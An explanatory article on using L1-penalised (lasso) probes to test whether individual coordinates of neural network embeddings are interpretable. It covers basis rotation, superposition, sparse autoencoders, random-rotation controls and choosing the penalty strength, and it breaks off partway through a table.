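# Sparse regression as a test of whether an embedding's coordinates are interpretable

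## Embeddings, coordinates and the question the test asks

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for an input, such as a word, a sentence or an image. A modern language model produces a new list at every layer, often with thousands of entries. Training adjusts the network until its predictions are good, but nobody decides in advance what the entries should mean.

Sparse regression can test whether individual entries of an embedding are meaningful. A researcher takes inputs with a known property, such as texts labelled French or not French, and fits a regression that predicts the label from the embedding while penalizing the use of many entries. If three entries predict the label about as well as all of them, those three are worth examining.

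The idea of writing meaning as numbers is older than neural language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) trace it in *Speech and Language Processing* to 1957 work by Osgood and colleagues, who scored each word on valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how much emotion it provokes) and dominance (how much control it suggests). On those scales "heartbreak" is the point (2.5, 5.7, 3.6). Each of these numbers is a *coordinate*, and it has a meaning because it is a score on a named scale.

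A network's embedding is a list of numbers in a fixed order, with no labels. For example, the sample reply in OpenAI's *Create embeddings*, a documentation page for developers, gives the text "Hello world" as 0.267, 0.535 and 0.802. These values are evidently placeholders, since they are 1, 2 and 3 scaled to unit length, but a real reply has the same form.

### The same information in many bases

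An embedding's coordinates depend on the *basis*, the set of directions along which we measure it. Suppose a network represents a text with two numbers. The first is 1 if the text is French and −1 if not, and the second is 1 if it is formal and −1 if informal. Now suppose we rotate the embedding by 45 degrees.

| Text | Original coordinates | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| French, formal | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
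| French, informal | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Not French, formal | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Not French, informal | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

Before the rotation, the first number alone shows whether a text is French. Afterwards, it is 0 for both a formal French text and an informal text in another language, so no cut-off on it classifies more than three of the four texts correctly. The second number does no better. But the sum of the two is 1.41 for every French text and −1.41 for every other text. The rotation can be reversed, so no information is lost, but identifying French texts now takes two coordinates instead of one.

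The same thing is possible in real language models. Most of them are transformers, in which a vector called the residual stream passes through the layers, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that for a common type of transformer, one can multiply this vector by any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) without changing the network's output. To do this, one multiplies the weights that create the first vector by Q, so that the vector starts out rotated. One also multiplies each layer's input weights by the inverse, Qᵀ, which undoes the rotation before the layer's nonlinear step, and its output weights by Q, which rotates the result again. A last Qᵀ undoes the rotation before the final prediction. Between layers the network only divides each vector by its length, which rotation does not change.

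Some transformers are an exception because they also subtract the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction along which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights. A transformer's residual stream therefore has infinitely many equivalent versions, with different coordinates and identical behaviour.

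*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a basis *non-privileged*, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes its coordinates more likely to be meaningful than any other direction. A basis is *privileged* when something in the architecture does make its coordinates more likely to be meaningful, usually a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. The layers between readings of the residual stream have such functions, and most researchers call the coordinates of these layers *neurons*. Even in a privileged basis, meanings may not line up with coordinates.

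An experiment on image recognition shows how much the choice of basis can matter in practice. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet, an early image network, using a version trained to recognise places. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent and measured the overlap with regions that people had labelled with a concept, such as an object or a texture. They counted the unit as a detector for that concept if the overlap was more than 4 per cent of the combined area, a lenient threshold. Then they rotated the 256 units at random. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, although a network that undoes the rotation classifies images exactly as before. If random directions were as interpretable as units, the number should have stayed about the same.

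Researchers can also search for a rotation that makes the coordinates interpretable. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, considers it unlikely that a single raw dimension of a word embedding describes positive sentiment, and covers methods that rotate the space so that each dimension has only a few large values. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) applies Varimax, a rotation method from classical factor analysis, to CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in a shared space. Statisticians had faced the same problem long before, because factor analysis fits the data equally well under any rotation and the analyst has to choose one.

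### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a linear or logistic regression from an embedding to a property. For an embedding with d coordinates h₁ to h_d, it computes

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

and predicts "French" if the result is above zero. Only the weights w and the constant b come from the fit. The network stays as it was, and for this reason Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers. A probe that is free to use every coordinate is a *dense probe*.

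If a dense probe does well on inputs it was not fitted to, the property can be recovered from the embedding by a weighted sum of its coordinates. Even this conclusion needs a baseline for comparison. When Alain and Bengio probed a small network for handwritten digits before any training, its random layers already reduced the error from 8 to 2 per cent. Belinkov (2021) also stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that a good probe does not establish that the network uses the property.

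A dense probe gives no evidence about whether individual coordinates are interpretable. Rotating the embedding from h to Qh and the weights from w to Qw leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so the best dense probe is equally accurate in every rotated basis, including those in which each coordinate mixes several features. In the French example, the rotation changes the weights from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), and both probes are perfect. But the number of non-zero weights rises from one to two, and the sum of their absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41. An L1 penalty is proportional to this sum.

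### Features and superposition

The researcher chooses the property that a probing experiment tests for, whereas a *feature* is a property that the network itself represents, whether or not people have a name for it. The field has no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues lean towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron", but concede that this is slightly circular. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) restricts the word to properties that most humans would recognise.

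A coordinate is *monosemantic* if it responds to exactly one feature. Whether it does depends on what counts as one feature, which could be as broad as French or as narrow as French nouns.

A *polysemantic* coordinate responds to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that one neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

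*Superposition* is the representation of more features than there are dimensions. A space with n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but it has room for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular, so a network can give each feature its own direction, with some interference between them. The interference does little harm when features are rare, because two of them seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network with two dimensions and five features, and when the features were rare enough, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

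Gurnee and colleagues call polysemantic neurons a consequence of superposition. That is probably true of many of them, but *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats the two phenomena as related but distinct, and Bricken and colleagues give a small example in which polysemanticity occurs without superposition. In their example, a network has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Only one feature is present at a time, and each calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but must split its prediction evenly among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. Bricken and colleagues also found in real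 training runs that networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time still had neurons that nobody could interpret cleanly.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer vector, whose entries are called *latents*, and then rebuilds the embedding from the few latents that are active. Each latent has its own direction in the original space, and the rebuilt embedding is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by the latent's value, plus a constant. Bricken and colleagues rewrote a layer of 512 neurons as 4,096 latents in their main analysis, and as many as 131,072 in others. Researchers hope that latents are closer to features than neurons are. A probe can use latents as coordinates in the same way it uses neurons.

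### Three meanings of "sparse"

A probe has *sparse weights* if few of its regression weights are non-zero. Weight sparsity describes how one property can be predicted from the embedding across a whole dataset.

An embedding has *sparse activations* if few of its coordinates are non-zero on any one input. This definition doesn't depend on a property or a probe. Word vectors made by simple counting have sparse activations because most of their entries are zero. Each entry counts how often one vocabulary word appears near the word being represented, and vocabularies commonly have 10,000 to 50,000 words, according to Jurafsky and Martin.

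A *sparse learned code*, such as the latents of an SAE, also has few active entries per input, but only because it was trained to. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) uses between 80 and 320 active latents out of 73,728 on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. These counts don't show that the model's own coordinates are sparse.

The L1 penalty makes the confusion worse because it appears in two of these places. A sparse probe applies it to the weights w, so the zeros appear in w. In the standard training objective for an SAE, which Korznikov and colleagues write as ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the first term measures how badly the rebuilt embedding x̂ matches the original x, and the second penalizes the latents' activations z, so the zeros appear in z.

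Sparse weights and sparse activations can come apart completely. Here are two made-up layers and the activations that each has on six texts.

| Text | French? | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French recipe | yes | 3, 1, 2, 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| French contract | yes | 3, 2, 4, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| French poem | yes | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| English recipe | no | 1, 1, 2, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
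| English contract | no | 1, 2, 4, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| English poem | no | 1, 4, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |

In layer A, every coordinate is active on every text, but a probe for French needs only the first one, with a cut-off at 2. In layer B, only one coordinate is active on each text, but a probe for French needs three coordinates. It gets four texts right with one coordinate and five with two. We measure activation sparsity by counting the active coordinates within each row, and weight sparsity by counting the columns the probe needs for all the rows together. Layer B's coordinates are still interpretable, but they stand for concepts narrower than "French". Bau and colleagues give exactly this sort of code, with one coordinate per concept, as their example of a fully interpretable representation.

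### The question, stated exactly

In this basis, how many coordinates does a probe need to predict this property nearly as well as a dense probe?

Gurnee and colleagues call a linear probe with at most k non-zero weights a *k-sparse probe*. Write A(k) for the accuracy of the best k-sparse probe and A(dense) for that of the dense probe, both on inputs held back from the fitting. The answer is the smallest k for which

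A(k) ≥ A(dense) − ε,

where ε is the loss of accuracy that the researcher will accept. With a small ε, the answer for French is 1 in the original two-dimensional example and 2 after the rotation. It is 1 in layer A and 3 in layer B.

The answer depends on the basis, so the claim "this network represents French sparsely" is incomplete unless it specifies the coordinates. The answer also depends on the dataset. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are random words, a coordinate that responds to any person is enough to separate the classes, so the experiment doesn't test for politicians specifically. The dense probe must also perform well. If it does no better than guessing, k = 0 satisfies the inequality and the result is uninformative.

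Finding the best k coordinates by trying every combination soon becomes impractical because a layer of 512 neurons has about 22 million possible triples. An L1 penalty is a substitute for that search and takes little computation.

A small k helps a human reader because a person can study three coordinates. The reader can collect the inputs on which each coordinate is largest, guess what those inputs have in common and check the guess on new ones. With 512 non-zero weights this is hopeless in practice, particularly when many of the weights cancel one another. Bricken and colleagues argue more generally that the space of a network's internal states is too large to search unless it splits into components that people can understand separately. This argument is not a measurement of how well people cope with long lists of weights, but it is hard to see how a reader would manage without some such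 split.

The word "separately" matters, though, because a short list of coordinates is only useful if each one is understandable. On a dataset of Korean and French news articles, the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean might well predict "Korean" on its own, so k would be 1. But it would be wrong to label it the Korean neuron, because it also fires on the other three kinds of text.

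## How an L1 penalty shows whether few coordinates suffice

The usual way to fit a sparse probe is the *lasso*, a form of linear regression that Tibshirani (1996) introduced in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*. Let X be a table of embeddings with one row for each of n texts and one column for each coordinate, and let y be the list of the property's values. The lasso finds the weights w that minimise

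(1/2n)‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖₁.

The first term is half the average squared error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the regularisation strength λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, and with a large enough λ every weight is zero. Tibshirani stated the problem as minimising the squared error while keeping the sum of the absolute weights at or below a limit t. The two versions have the same solutions, and a smaller t corresponds to a larger λ.

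Most properties in probing experiments are yes-or-no facts, for which logistic regression is more natural. Let yᵢ be 1 if text i has the property and 0 if not, and let pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·xᵢ + b))) be the probability that the probe gives to "yes". The penalised version minimises

−(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖₁.

The penalty works the same way in both, but the arithmetic is simpler for the lasso. In what follows, y and every coordinate have mean zero, which removes the constant b, and every coordinate has variance 1.

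### Why some weights are exactly zero

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the lasso has an explicit solution. Write zⱼ for the covariance of coordinate j with the property, which is the average of xᵢⱼyᵢ over the texts. Multiplying out the square turns the lasso objective into a constant plus

Σⱼ (½wⱼ² − zⱼwⱼ + λ|wⱼ|).

No term contains two different weights, so we can minimise over each weight separately. For positive wⱼ, the slope of the bracket is wⱼ − zⱼ + λ, which is zero at wⱼ = zⱼ − λ. This solution is only positive if zⱼ is greater than λ. By the same argument, there is a negative solution wⱼ = zⱼ + λ if zⱼ is less than −λ. If zⱼ lies between −λ and λ, the bracket increases in both directions from zero, so the minimum is at zero itself. In one formula,

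wⱼ = sign(zⱼ)·max(|zⱼ| − λ, 0).

Statisticians call this *soft thresholding*. With λ = 0.1, a covariance of 0.6 gives a weight of 0.5, a covariance of −0.3 gives −0.2, and a covariance of 0.08 gives exactly 0. So a coordinate enters the probe only if its covariance exceeds λ in absolute value. The logistic version has no such formula, but a similar rule determines its zeros. A coordinate has zero weight at the optimum only if the average of xᵢⱼ(yᵢ − pᵢ), its covariance with the probe's remaining errors, is at most λ in absolute value.

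*Ridge regression* uses a squared penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖₂², where ‖w‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights. The same calculation gives wⱼ = zⱼ/(1 + λ), which is zero only if zⱼ is zero. The coordinate with a covariance of 0.08 gets a weight of 0.073. As Tibshirani describes it, ridge regression scales the weights by a constant factor, whereas the lasso moves them towards zero by a constant amount, stopping at zero.

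The difference comes from how each penalty treats very small weights. Raising a weight from 0 to 0.001 improves the fit by about 0.001 × |zⱼ|. The L1 penalty adds 0.001 × λ, so the weight stays at 0 unless |zⱼ| is greater than λ. The ridge penalty adds only 0.0000005 × λ, so almost any covariance is enough to make the weight nonzero.

An *L0 penalty* directly penalises the number of non-zero weights. It is easy to apply when coordinates are uncorrelated. Including coordinate j reduces the error term by zⱼ²/2, so one keeps the coordinate if that reduction exceeds the penalty for a non-zero weight. When coordinates are correlated, the value of each depends on which others are already in the probe, so one cannot judge them separately. Gurnee and colleagues note that finding the best k neurons out of d is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently, though for small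 k they could still find a set and prove it optimal. The L1 penalty avoids this search because the objective is convex. Any local minimum is therefore a global one, and an algorithm that adjusts one weight at a time can reach it.

The lasso often comes close to selecting the best subset, but it isn't guaranteed to match it. In Tibshirani's main example, which predicts a marker for prostate cancer from eight clinical measurements, the lasso and an exhaustive search selected the same three measurements. The lasso's weights were smaller because it shrinks every weight it keeps. A common remedy is to use the penalty only to choose coordinates, then fit an ordinary regression on them. Gurnee and colleagues select neurons by several methods and likewise refit a logistic regression on the chosen neurons each time.

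### Why the result depends on the basis

Rotating the embedding and a probe's weights w together preserves the probe's predictions and the sum of the squared weights, which is the squared length of w. The rotated weights Qw therefore have the same ridge objective in the rotated basis as w has in the original one. So the best weights in the rotated basis are the best original weights, rotated, and they give identical predictions. Ng (2004) proves this for logistic regression in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, and lists L1-penalised logistic regression among the methods for which it fails.

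An L1 penalty depends on the choice of basis because rotation can change the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length 1 in d dimensions, this sum ranges from 1, when the vector lies along one axis, to √d, when all its entries have the same absolute value. With 100 coordinates, the penalty on the same probe can therefore be ten times as large in one basis as in another.

An example embedding has 100 uncorrelated coordinates and no noise. In one basis, the property equals the first coordinate. In a rotated basis, it is the sum of all 100 coordinates, each weighted by 0.1. R² is the share of the property's variance that the probe explains.

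| | Property on one coordinate | Property spread over 100 |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | one of 1 | 100 of 0.1 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 10 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.05 | one of 0.952, R² = 0.998 | 100 of 0.095, R² = 0.998 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.05 | one of 0.95, R² = 0.9975 | 100 of 0.05, R² = 0.75 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.1 | one of 0.9, R² = 0.99 | none, R² = 0 |

With λ = 0.05, the lasso shrinks every non-zero weight by 0.05. In the first basis, the resulting error is 0.05 times one coordinate, with variance 0.05² = 0.0025. In the second, there are 100 such errors, and their variances add up to 0.25. Raising λ to 0.1 removes all 100 coordinates at once because each has a covariance of exactly 0.1 with the target.

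With exact covariances, the lasso keeps either all the coordinates in the second basis or none of them, so it does not produce a short list where none exists. In practice, we estimate the covariances from a limited number of texts. With 400 texts, sampling error moves each estimate by about 0.05, so at λ = 0.2 two or three of the 100 coordinates will probably pass the threshold by chance. A reader could mistake these for the coordinates that represent the property, but they predict it poorly. Even after refitting without a penalty, any k coordinates in this basis explain only k per cent of the variance.

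Basis dependence also affects how many labelled texts a probe needs. Ng proves that if a few coordinates are enough to predict the label, the number of examples that L1-penalised logistic regression needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of coordinates. For any rotation-invariant method, there is a problem in which the label depends on a single coordinate but the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of coordinates. Such a method treats all directions alike, so it cannot take advantage of the label depending on only one coordinate. In Ng's simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant coordinate, the error of ridge logistic regression approached 50 per cent, the rate of random guessing, as the number of coordinates rose to 1,000, while the L1 version was hardly affected.

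*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, 2024) shows that rotation-invariant methods keep this disadvantage when the labels are noisy, even with more examples than coordinates. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves a similar gap for the logistic loss.

With 500 labelled texts and 5,000 coordinates, a probe that uses three coordinates may be more accurate on new texts than the dense probe, which is usually a ridge probe. This would be good evidence that the basis suits the property, because rotating the embedding would remove the advantage. But the dense probe's accuracy would then be a poor estimate of how much information about the property the embedding contains, and A(k) ≥ A(dense) − ε would be too easy to satisfy.

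### The rotated-basis control

A few coordinates can be enough in any basis if the property has a large effect on the embedding. Suppose French texts differ from others by 60 units along one direction in a 100-dimensional space, and every coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In a basis that spreads this difference evenly, each coordinate shifts by 6 for French texts. A cut-off halfway between the two groups' means is three standard deviations from each, so it misclassifies about one text in 740. Any single coordinate is therefore enough to identify French, and k is 1, but this result doesn't show whether any of the coordinates is special.

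The remedy is to repeat the test in random bases:

1. Find the smallest number of coordinates that comes within ε of the dense probe in the original basis. To do this, fit the probe at many values of λ, refit without a penalty on each selected set, and measure accuracy on held-out texts.
2. Draw a random rotation Q and apply it to all the embeddings, including the held-out ones.
3. Repeat the whole of the first step on the rotated embeddings, with the same target accuracy.
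4. Do this for many rotations and see where the original number falls among the rotated ones.

If the original basis were a random rotation, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of needing fewer coordinates than all 99 other random rotations.

In the example with 100 uncorrelated coordinates, we can calculate the control's results. A random rotation spreads the property unevenly across the coordinates. The best single coordinate typically explains about 7 per cent of the variance, and it takes about 55 coordinates to explain 95 per cent. The original basis needs one coordinate to reach that level, while the evenly spread basis needs 95, which makes it worse than a random basis. Real coordinates are correlated, so a researcher has to run the rotations rather than rely on these figures.

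Bases must be compared at equal accuracy, not equal λ. At λ = 0.1 in the table, the regression uses no coordinates from the evenly spread basis and one from the original, so counting coordinates alone would favour the wrong basis.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran a closely related control on the residual streams of 12 language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They tested properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is. In one experiment, they picked the coordinate that correlated best with the property on some of the data and measured its correlation on the rest, which amounts to a probe with k = 1. Then they rotated the embeddings at random and repeated the procedure. The original coordinates did slightly better on average for all five groups of properties. The correlation was higher by 0.018 for syntax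 and by 0.054 for ratings of how strongly people experience a word through senses such as sight and touch.

They also looked for the best rotation, and it beat the original basis in all 12 models for every group of properties. A single rotation fitted to all 16 tasks together did about as well as a separate rotation for each task. A basis can therefore pass the random-rotation control and still be far from the best one.

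In another experiment, de Varda and colleagues fitted ridge probes and measured the kurtosis of the weights, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. In every model, kurtosis was higher in the original basis than under random rotations. They conclude that a model reads each property from a small subset of units. This seems too strong, because the probe could also need hundreds of smaller weights even when kurtosis is high. The weights also belong to the researchers' probe, so they are not direct evidence of what the model reads.

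### The scale of the coordinates

The L1 penalty also depends on the units of each coordinate. If we multiply a coordinate by 10, a weight one-tenth as large has the same effect on the prediction, and the penalty on it falls to a tenth. If two neurons carry the same information, the lasso therefore selects the one with larger activations, even though the difference in size may be unrelated to what they mean. So researchers usually standardise the coordinates first, as Tibshirani did.

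Whether to standardise the coordinates is also a choice. A coordinate that is 1 on one text in a thousand and 0 on the others has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Standardising multiplies it by about 32, so using it adds no more to the L1 penalty than using a coordinate that varies on every text. This is reasonable if rare coordinates are the interesting ones, as they often are in a sparse autoencoder, but not if a coordinate is small because it is mostly noise.

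Standardising also interferes with rotation. A rotated coordinate mixes the original ones, so if those are correlated, its variance is generally not 1. Standardising again after the rotation treats every basis the same way, but then even ridge regression is no longer exactly rotation-invariant. A dense probe without a penalty avoids the problem, if there are enough texts to fit one. Extreme inputs may also need to be excluded. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence and some final tokens because, in most of their models, these had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest and inflated the results.

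### Reasons to expect meaningful axes

The rotation control is worth running because a network's axes may not be arbitrary in a privileged basis, such as a layer of neurons. These layers often use the ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and the 45-degree rotation from the earlier French example then gives (0.71, 0.71). If we rotate first, (1, −1) becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, rotating a layer of neurons before the ReLU and undoing the rotation after it changes what the network computes. Ashkboos and colleagues showed that one can rotate the residual stream and undo the rotation later without changing what the network computes.

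This shows only that the neuron axes differ from other directions. Training might still place features without regard to those axes. Khosla and Williams (2023) tested this in *Soft Matching Distance* by comparing networks trained from different random weights. If the axes are arbitrary, we shouldn't expect the individual neurons of two such networks to match, even if the networks represent the same information.

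They began with two copies of ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, trained on the same set of photographs. They paired the neurons in a layer of one copy with those in the other to make the average correlation between partners as high as possible. Then they gradually rotated one layer, from no rotation to a completely random one, and recomputed the best pairing at each step. The correlation fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both an early layer and a late one. It also fell when the two networks had different architectures (in this case they used a "soft" pairing, which lets a neuron have several partners) and when the networks were trained on different datasets.

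The neurons' axes are therefore reproducible to some extent, which random directions would not be. But an axis can be reproducible without being interpretable, and Khosla and Williams say that most hidden units have no recognisable meaning, as far as they can tell.

In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) looked for the cause using small networks that compress and reconstruct images. The method rotates a spotlight, a cone with its tip at the origin, through the plane containing two privileged directions and measures the share of activation vectors inside the cone at each angle. In trained networks, this share rose sharply as the cone passed some of the privileged directions, although in many planes it hardly changed. In untrained networks, it stayed low.

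Bird deliberately chose these privileged directions to differ from the neurons' own axes. In one network with 24 neurons, the nonlinear function acted along 48 other directions. The activations gathered around some of those directions and not around the neurons' axes, so the alignment came from the nonlinearity, not from the neurons themselves. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), a follow-up study, corroborates the result. Both studies concern small networks, and Bird removed other possible influences, such as normalisation, that large models have. Bird also notes that alignment across a whole dataset suggests that each neuron represents one concept but does not prove it, although some of the networks did contain such neurons.

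Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that if two networks are minimal solutions to a hard enough task, and each one's representation maps onto the other's by a linear function plus a constant, then their privileged axes must match. Large language models may not be minimal solutions.

The residual stream has no nonlinearity of its own, and Gurnee and colleagues saw no reason to expect sparse representations there, apart from quirks of optimisation. De Varda and colleagues nevertheless found a small preference for its original axes. When they matched coordinates between different language models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and it was higher with the original axes in all 12 pairs. The preference was close to zero before training and grew during it. One possible cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm,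 which scales the update of every weight separately and so does not treat all directions alike.

Embedding models for search and similar tasks can lack even this. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026) notes that learned representations are often unaffected by rotation, which makes their individual dimensions interchangeable. It studies a training method that breaks this symmetry by requiring the first entries of the vector to work as a shorter embedding on their own. If a model is trained without anything that breaks the symmetry, there is little reason to expect a sparse probe in the original coordinates to succeed, and its failure would not be informative about the model.

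### The argument, premise by premise

To conclude from a sparse probe that a property has a few interpretable coordinates, one needs four premises.

| Premise | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The property is linearly readable from the embedding. | The dense probe's accuracy on held-out texts, compared with a baseline |
| A few coordinates predict it nearly as well as all of them. | The accuracy of the sparse probe at each number of coordinates |
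| A random basis would not do as well. | Refitting after random rotations |
| Each selected coordinate can itself be understood. | Nothing in the regression |

An embedding can contain information that a linear probe cannot read. In the example with French and formal texts, the two original coordinates completely determine the property "French or formal, but not both", yet no linear probe classifies more than three of the four texts correctly. If a dense probe performs poorly, the test therefore does not apply, and the network may still represent the property.

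The L1 fit tests whether a few coordinates are enough. The answer depends on λ, for which there are several competing rules, and on ε, which the researcher chooses. The fit shows that some small set works, but not that it is the only one. When coordinates are correlated, another sample of texts may give a different selection.

Using an ordinary lasso fit to test whether coordinates are interpretable assumes that a random basis would do worse. Many probing experiments report results only for the original coordinates. Without a comparison, a small k may just mean that the property is easy to detect. Repeating the fit in a random basis takes little extra work, so there is little reason to omit this control when the claim is about the basis.

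No version of the regression tests whether a person can understand the selected coordinates. The fit uses only the coordinates' values on the labelled texts, so it cannot show, for example, that the "Korean" neuron also responds to citations and HTTP requests. Comparing the fit with one on randomly rotated coordinates does not help either, because a polysemantic neuron can predict a property far better than any random direction. De Varda and colleagues say of their own result that a privileged axis does not have to be monosemantic. Checking what a coordinate means requires inputs from outside the probing dataset.

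## Choosing the strength of the penalty

The regularisation strength λ largely determines how many coordinates a sparse probe uses. A result such as "22 coordinates predict whether a text is French" therefore depends on λ, and the common ways of choosing it can give very different counts.

The range of useful values has a definite upper end. With the lasso as defined above, a coordinate can enter an empty probe only if its covariance with the property exceeds λ in absolute value. Every weight is therefore zero when λ is at or above

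λ_max = max_j |x_jᵀy|/n,

where x_j is the column of values for coordinate j. The formula assumes that y and the coordinates have mean zero. It also works for logistic regression if we subtract the mean from the 0-or-1 labels, because an empty probe gives every text the same probability, namely the share of texts with the property.

Lowering λ from λ_max produces a *path* of solutions. Take three uncorrelated coordinates whose covariances with the property are 0.6, −0.3 and 0.08. The path starts at λ = 0.6 with no coordinates. At λ = 0.3 the first coordinate has a weight of 0.3 and the second is about to enter. At λ = 0.08 the first two weights are 0.52 and −0.22, and the third coordinate is about to enter. At λ = 0 the weights are 0.6, −0.3 and 0.08, which is the ordinary least-squares fit. When coordinates are correlated, one can drop out again as λ falls, because coordinates that entered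 later replace its contribution. Software usually computes the path at about 100 values of λ between λ_max and a small fraction of it.

If there are more texts than coordinates, the path ends at the unpenalised dense probe. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 texts, it ends at a fit that reproduces every training label using at most 1,000 non-zero weights. Such a fit is a poor baseline, so it is better to fit the dense probe separately, usually with a ridge penalty.

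A value of λ means little without the formula it belongs to. The version used here divides the squared error by 2n. Some papers divide by n, which doubles the λ needed for the same fit, and others don't divide at all, which multiplies the λ needed by 2n. The lasso in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, follows the 1/2n version. Logistic regression in scikit-learn takes a number C that multiplies the summed loss, so a larger C means a weaker penalty, with C equal to 1/(nλ). A λ of 0.01 corresponds to C = 0.1 with 1,000 texts and to C = 0.001 with 100,000. A researcher who leaves C at its default of 1 and collects ten times as many texts cuts λ to a tenth, perhaps without noticing. Reporting λ as a fraction of λ_max avoids most of this confusion.

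### Choosing λ for prediction

The most common method is *cross-validation*. The researcher splits the labelled texts into, say, ten parts, fits the path on nine of them and measures the error on the tenth, repeating this until each part has been left out once. The researcher then chooses the λ with the lowest average error. This is a sensible way to find the penalty that gives the best predictions on new texts.

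Probing studies often choose λ this way. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted L1-penalised logistic probes to sparse autoencoder latents for 113 yes-or-no properties. They tried ten settings of each probing method and kept the one with the highest AUC on validation data. The *AUC* is the probability that a probe scores a random text with the property higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

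The *one-standard-error rule* favours smaller probes by choosing the largest λ whose average cross-validation error is within one standard error of the lowest. The reasoning is that the data can't clearly distinguish such a probe from the best one, so the simpler probe is preferable. But one standard error is a convention, not a test of whether the probes differ. Two probes evaluated on the same texts tend to make the same mistakes, so the difference between their accuracies can often be estimated more precisely than either accuracy.

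Cross-validation is a good way to choose λ for prediction. *Risk-consistency of cross-validation with lasso-type procedures* (2013) proves that, under certain conditions, the prediction error of a cross-validated lasso approaches that of the best sparse linear predictor almost as fast as if the ideal λ had been known beforehand. The paper does not prove that the cross-validated lasso selects the right variables, and it cites earlier negative results as a reason to doubt that this can be guaranteed, although the lasso selected variables fairly well in the paper's own simulations.

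### Why the best predictor uses too many coordinates

*High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) proves that the lasso can need different penalties for good prediction and correct selection. This happens even in a very easy case, where all the variables are uncorrelated except for one pair, and the task is to predict one member of the pair from all the other variables, so exactly one predictor is relevant. The number of variables grows with the number of observations, and λ is set to the value that predicts best on new data, which cross-validation can only estimate. The probability of selecting the wrong set of variables still approaches 1, and the selected set includes many irrelevant ones. With a larger λ, the lasso can find the right set.

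The L1 penalty both removes coordinates and shrinks the weights of those that remain. A penalty strong enough to exclude the irrelevant coordinates also shrinks the relevant weight a good deal, which makes predictions worse. A smaller λ predicts better, even though it lets in some irrelevant coordinates with tiny weights.

To estimate roughly how large the effect is, suppose a layer has 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, only one of which is related to the property, and we have 1,000 labelled texts. The part of the property that this coordinate can't predict is noise with variance 1. The table gives the average number of irrelevant coordinates in the probe, and how far its squared error on new texts exceeds the unavoidable error of 1.

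| λ | Irrelevant coordinates selected | Extra error, lasso weights | Extra error, refitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 11 | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.004 |

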